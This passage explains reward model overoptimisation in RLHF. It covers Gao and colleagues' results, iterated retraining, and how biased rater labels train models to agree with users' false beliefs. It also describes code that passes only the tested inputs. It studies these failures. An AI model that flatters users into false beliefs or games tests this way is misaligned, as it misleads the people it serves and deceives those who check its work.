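Random errors in the score can't by themselves explain why quality falls. If the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the variance of the true reward, the true reward rises on average by two thirds of any increase in the score, so average quality never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the length example, this happens when answers pass 200 words.

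Overoptimization also occurs when a model is trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, overoptimisation occurred even though the gold standard was itself a scalar function of the text, unaffected by mood, income or memory. A single score can therefore fail under optimisation pressure even when it is exactly the right thing to learn, so the experiment can't support the claim, sometimes made, that overoptimisation shows human preferences don't fit into a scalar function. This choice of gold standard also means that the curves leave out any harm that occurs because the labels don't match what people want, as the researchers acknowledge.

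### Retraining on fresh labels

If the approximation is only local, the obvious remedy is to make a new one whenever the language model has moved. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the latest model's answers, fits a new reward model, trains again and repeats. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds adds

$$b\,d\ln k$$

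to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,bd$. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also leaves the losses from random noise as they were.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion again replaced the raters. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains diminished after the third. Restarting each round from the original model was safe but limited how far training could go. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

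Pooling the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones. This makes sense because the gold model that supplied the labels stayed the same, so the old labels were still correct. If the labels had come from people whose preferences shifted between rounds, pooling would have averaged their old and new preferences. A developer would then have to choose between a reward model that covers more kinds of answer and one that reflects what people want now.

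### When training amplifies a bias

New labels from the same raters also repeat the same biases. Shapira and colleagues give a formula for how training changes a bias. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Training then makes the model more sycophantic if and only if $g$ has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$. When training changes the model only slightly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

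Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and 55% of raters prefer agreement to correction. If the answers are otherwise alike, agreeing answers score 0.20 higher. With β at 0.1, full optimisation raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%, even though the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly.

The raters' bias has to be measured by their average log odds of preferring agreement, across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average has the same sign as the agreeing answers' average score minus the correcting answers' average score. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine tenths of these pairs, but 99% prefer correction in the rest, perhaps because the false belief is dangerous. The average log odds are then −0.28, so the reward model gives correcting answers a higher average score, even though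 a majority prefers agreement in most pairs.

Strong optimisation can reverse this, because its effect depends more on the highest scores than on the average. In a hypothetical case, all correcting answers score 0, 99% of agreeing answers score −1, and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Training with β at 1 nearly halves the original odds of agreement, but training with β at 0.5, which is stronger optimisation, multiplies them by about four.

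To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% may not hold for answers a chatbot would give without such instructions.

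The same reasoning applies to any hidden context that pushes labels in a consistent direction. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressed raters reward comfort. If they are right, $g$ can measure how comforting an answer is, and the formula describes how much more comforting the chatbot will become.

### What the penalty can and can't do

The standard protection against all this is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps answers in the range where a local approximation should hold. But Gao and colleagues found that training with the penalty gave the same gold score as training without it and stopping at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

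A developer then has to decide how far is far enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

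$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of it.

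The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best gain achieved rose roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, even when random errors had changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but either way the returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

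The penalty also works the same way whether a score gap comes from good judgement or from bias. In the sycophancy example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would limit agreement to 23% instead of 65%, but it would limit a useful quality with the same score gap, such as clearer explanations, just as much.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. The correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. It also works only on a bias that someone has already identified.

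### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, developers don't need a rater to judge each answer. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests. The result doesn't depend on when the check is run or whether the answer flatters anyone. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours a wrong answer, the fault lies in the specification. In preference training, by contrast, a reward model that favours agreement may be reproducing the raters' choices correctly.

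People still decide what automated tests check. Code that returns the right output only for the tested inputs will pass, and a correct solution can pass even if nobody understands its explanation. Grading against a written rubric reduces the rater's role less than testing does, because a person or a language model still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion.

When a program can fully check an answer, though, a learned score is a poor substitute. A few lines of code can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u", but the best reward model on RewardBench 2 picked the right answer to such prompts only 66% of the time. No program can check whether the user panicking about a presentation should get the blunt answer or the sympathetic one, so a developer still has to ask people.
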